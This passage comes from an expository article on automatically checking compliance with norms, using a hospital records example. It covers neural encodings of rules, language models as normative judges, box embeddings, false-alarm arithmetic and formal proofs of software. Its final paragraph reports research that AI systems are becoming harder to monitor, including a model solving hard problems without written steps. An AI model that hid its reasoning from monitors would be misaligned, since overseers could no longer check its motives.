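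Boella and colleagues tested the method on rules from the 2007 RoboCup, a football competition for robots. They reduced the teams to two players and added some instructions from a coach. One norm requires a player with the ball to pass when an opponent approaches. Another forbids hitting an opponent and requires a player who does so anyway to minimize the impact. The network starts with these rules and then learns from examples. If referees punish players for kicking the ball backwards, for instance, the network can learn a new prohibition and when it applies. Boella and colleagues report that starting from the encoded rules helped the network learn norms better. They left out dilemmas, in which an agent has two duties but cannot fulfil both.

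Training can change the weights enough to break a norm, just as it can break other rules set by hand. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017), which also combines input/output logic with networks, describes translating a trained network back into logic to explain it. The hospital could compare such a translation with its original norms, as long as the translation is accurate.

### Language models as judges

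A language model has no separate inputs for facts or outputs for duties, so anyone who uses it as a judge has to describe the case in words. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well models reason about duties with how well they handle *epistemic* reasoning, which concerns what must or might be true. Even the best models were often inconsistent in basic inferences, such as inferring "Ana may log the read" from "Ana must log the read". Which kind of reasoning the models handled better depended on the task, whereas cognitive scientists commonly assume that people find reasoning about norms easier.

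Like people, the models also showed *content effects*, meaning that an argument's subject matter influenced their judgement of its logic. They had particular difficulty with negation in syllogisms, which matters for norms because a prohibition is an obligation not to do something.

The wording of a case can matter too. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) studies how modal expressions, such as "must", affect language models' normative judgements. It also describes DeonticBERT, a system that classifies a norm by using a language model to predict a missing deontic keyword, then translating that keyword into a label. This requires the keyword to match the norm's actual force, which is not always the case in rule books. For example, "visitors will sign in at the desk" expresses an obligation with "will" instead of "must".

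A tester can find some of these faults without knowing the right verdict by asking the same model whether Ana must log the read, whether she may log it and whether she is forbidden to. In standard deontic logic, "must" requires "may" and excludes "forbidden", so if the answers break either rule, at least one of them is wrong. This check can't detect wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

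### From a geometric limit to a wrong verdict

On the number line, Ben is at 1.5, his patient Carl is at 12.5, and Dora, whom Carl supervises, is at 14. Shifts add up to the same total in any order, so the embedding wrongly implies that Ben may read Dora's record. The hospital's ban applies only to people without permission, so if Ben opens the record, the false permission exempts him from the ban and the verdict is that he did nothing wrong.

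The embedding may still be weakly faithful, because nothing in the hospital's knowledge base contradicts "Ben may read Dora's record". But if a norm has exceptions, an extra statement like this can cancel a duty. A checker that relies on such an embedding therefore needs strong faithfulness for every statement that appears in an exception.

More data won't correct this error while the bands stay as they are, because the error occurs wherever the entities are placed. Every doctor who treats a supervisor gets false permission to read the records of the people that supervisor oversees.

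The rule against being prescriber, dispenser and auditor at once fails differently. Because of Helly's property, a box embedding can encode "nobody does all three jobs" only if it separates two of the job boxes. Suppose it separates Prescriber and Dispenser. Ana does both jobs, which the hospital allows, but the readout can show only one. If it shows prescribing, a checker will wrongly flag the drugs she dispenses as unauthorized. If Emil takes on all three jobs, the readout shows at most two of them, so the checker misses the breach.

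However, a norm doesn't require three jobs to be impossible for one person. It only has to classify anyone who does all three as in breach. We can therefore replace the contradiction with a class:

$$\text{Prescriber}\sqcap\text{Dispenser}\sqcap\text{Auditor}\sqsubseteq\text{Breach}.$$

Boxes can represent this rule. In the earlier planar arrangement, the three job boxes intersect in the unit square, while Ana, Ben and Dora each lie in two boxes and outside the square. If that square represents breaches of the rule, the readout flags Emil at $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and none of the other three. The rule also applies to employees who join later, and Emil's breach doesn't make the knowledge base inconsistent. The obstacle came from encoding a prohibition as an impossibility. Rewording the rule in this way doesn't fix Ben's false permission, because the embedding still gets the facts about permission wrong.

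### Misread facts and rare breaches

Even with suitable regions, a checker can misread the facts. Suppose it reads each of the five facts about Ana correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent. The probability that all five are right is

$$0.98^5\approx 0.904.$$

If each of five facts is right 98% of the time, the probability that all five are right ranges from 90%, if the errors never coincide, to 98%, if they always do. If the errors are independent, each fact would need an accuracy of 99.8% for all five to be right 99% of the time. With twenty facts at 98% and independent errors, all are right only 67% of the time. Some errors don't change the verdict, though. For example, if Ana logged the read, it doesn't matter whether there was an emergency.

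Rare breaches create another problem. Suppose that 1 read in 1,000 is a breach, and that the checker detects 90% of breaches but also flags 1% of lawful reads. Among 100,000 reads there are 100 breaches, of which it catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 lawful reads, so the share of real breaches among the alarms is

$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%.$$

The table shows how this share changes with the rate of false alarms, if the checker still detects 90% of breaches.

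| Lawful reads flagged | Real alarms if 1 read in 1,000 is a breach | Real alarms if 1 read in 100 is a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% |

Raising the detection rate would help much less. If the checker caught all 100 breaches but still flagged 1% of lawful reads, only 9% of alarms would be real. Checking every alarm a second time would help more. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. But two checks that use the same embedding don't make independent errors.

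A detection rate of 90% also doesn't show which breaches the checker misses. With the embedding that gives Ben a false permission, the missed 10% could be exactly the cases in which a doctor reads the record of somebody whose supervisor is a patient. Those people would then have no protection, even though the checker catches most breaches overall.

### Judging compliance inside the vector space

A checker can compute its verdict directly from activations, using either a probe trained on lawful and unlawful cases or regions of activation space that represent duties and breaches. This works best when a few fixed norms apply to a very large number of events. The model has already computed the activations, so the check adds little computation. The method can also use information that doesn't appear in the model's output, such as its reason for opening a record. If the norms concern only a few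 classes, a suitable output layer can guarantee that the labels satisfy them.

The checker's drawback is that it gives a verdict without a derivation. If it clears Ben, the auditor cannot tell from the score whether Ben had permission or whether the permission is an artifact of the geometry. Guaranteed labels can also have unintended meanings, as happens with reasoning shortcuts. Changing a norm is also difficult because someone must retrain the probe or move the regions, and moving one region can add or remove other rules.

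### Decoding facts for an explicit reasoner

The vector space could instead supply only facts, such as "Ben treats Carl", while an ordinary program applies the norms. The program composes relations in the right order, correctly applies the three-job rule, and can list the facts and norms behind each verdict. The hospital can add an exception without retraining anything. This arrangement works best when there are many norms that change often but each case depends on a few simple facts.

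Many of these facts can be looked up without decoding the model's activations. The staff register records whom Ana supervises, while the activations show at most how the model represents that relationship. Decoding is useful mainly for facts about the model itself, such as whether it represented the situation as an emergency.

The reasoner uses its input as given, including any errors, so the calculation for five facts applies in full. Missing facts are as serious as wrong ones. If the decoder misses the emergency, a rule with the condition "not known to be an emergency" treats the case as an ordinary read, and Ana gets a false alarm. If the decoder misses the read, the reasoner derives no duty and doesn't detect the breach. A safer program would return "undetermined" whenever an unknown fact could change the verdict, but people would then have to decide more cases.

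Somebody also has to translate the norms into logic. "Whoever reads a record must log it" could mean one entry for each read or one for each record. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, study the same problem in mathematics, where AI systems translate written arguments into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. They also give examples of AI translations that changed the meaning. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, for instance, they found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The general result means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every rule book, though a person can still translate five hospital rules correctly.

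### Checking a plan, program or proof

A third option is to check the model's output instead of its activations. If the model has to submit a plan before it acts, a program can check the steps and reject any plan that would open a record without permission or read one without logging it. If the model writes software, one can ask for a proof that the software always follows the norm.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs have historically taken experts years. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a program on a large number of generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test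 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

Rocq, a proof checker, tested whether each proof established the stated property. The check did not require access to Claude's activations or depend on how Claude had found the proof, so none of the limits on embeddings applies to it. In the hospital, a similar proof could establish that the records software never opens a record without permission and logs every time it opens one.

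The guarantee covers only the property that was proved, and it holds only if the computer behaves as the proof assumes. EconoTimes notes that the proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. A property can also be too weak for its purpose. Software that never opens any record satisfies "no record is opened without permission", but a doctor couldn't use it to read the records they are allowed to see.

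The stated property may not be the intended one. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. The checker would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a correct proof of a true statement that is weaker than intended. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). Long definitions make such gaps hard to spot. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate ones.

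A checked proof also isn't evidence about the reasoning that came with it, because, as Bastounis and colleagues point out, Lean can accept a proof of a correct formal statement even when the original written proof is wrong. This hardly matters for the records software, because the hospital needs the conclusion to be true, but it matters when the norm concerns reasons. Suppose the hospital forbids opening records out of curiosity. The plan "open Carl's record, then log the read" is the same whatever the motive, so the checker would have to look for the motive in the model's written reasoning, which may not contain it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra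 could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps.
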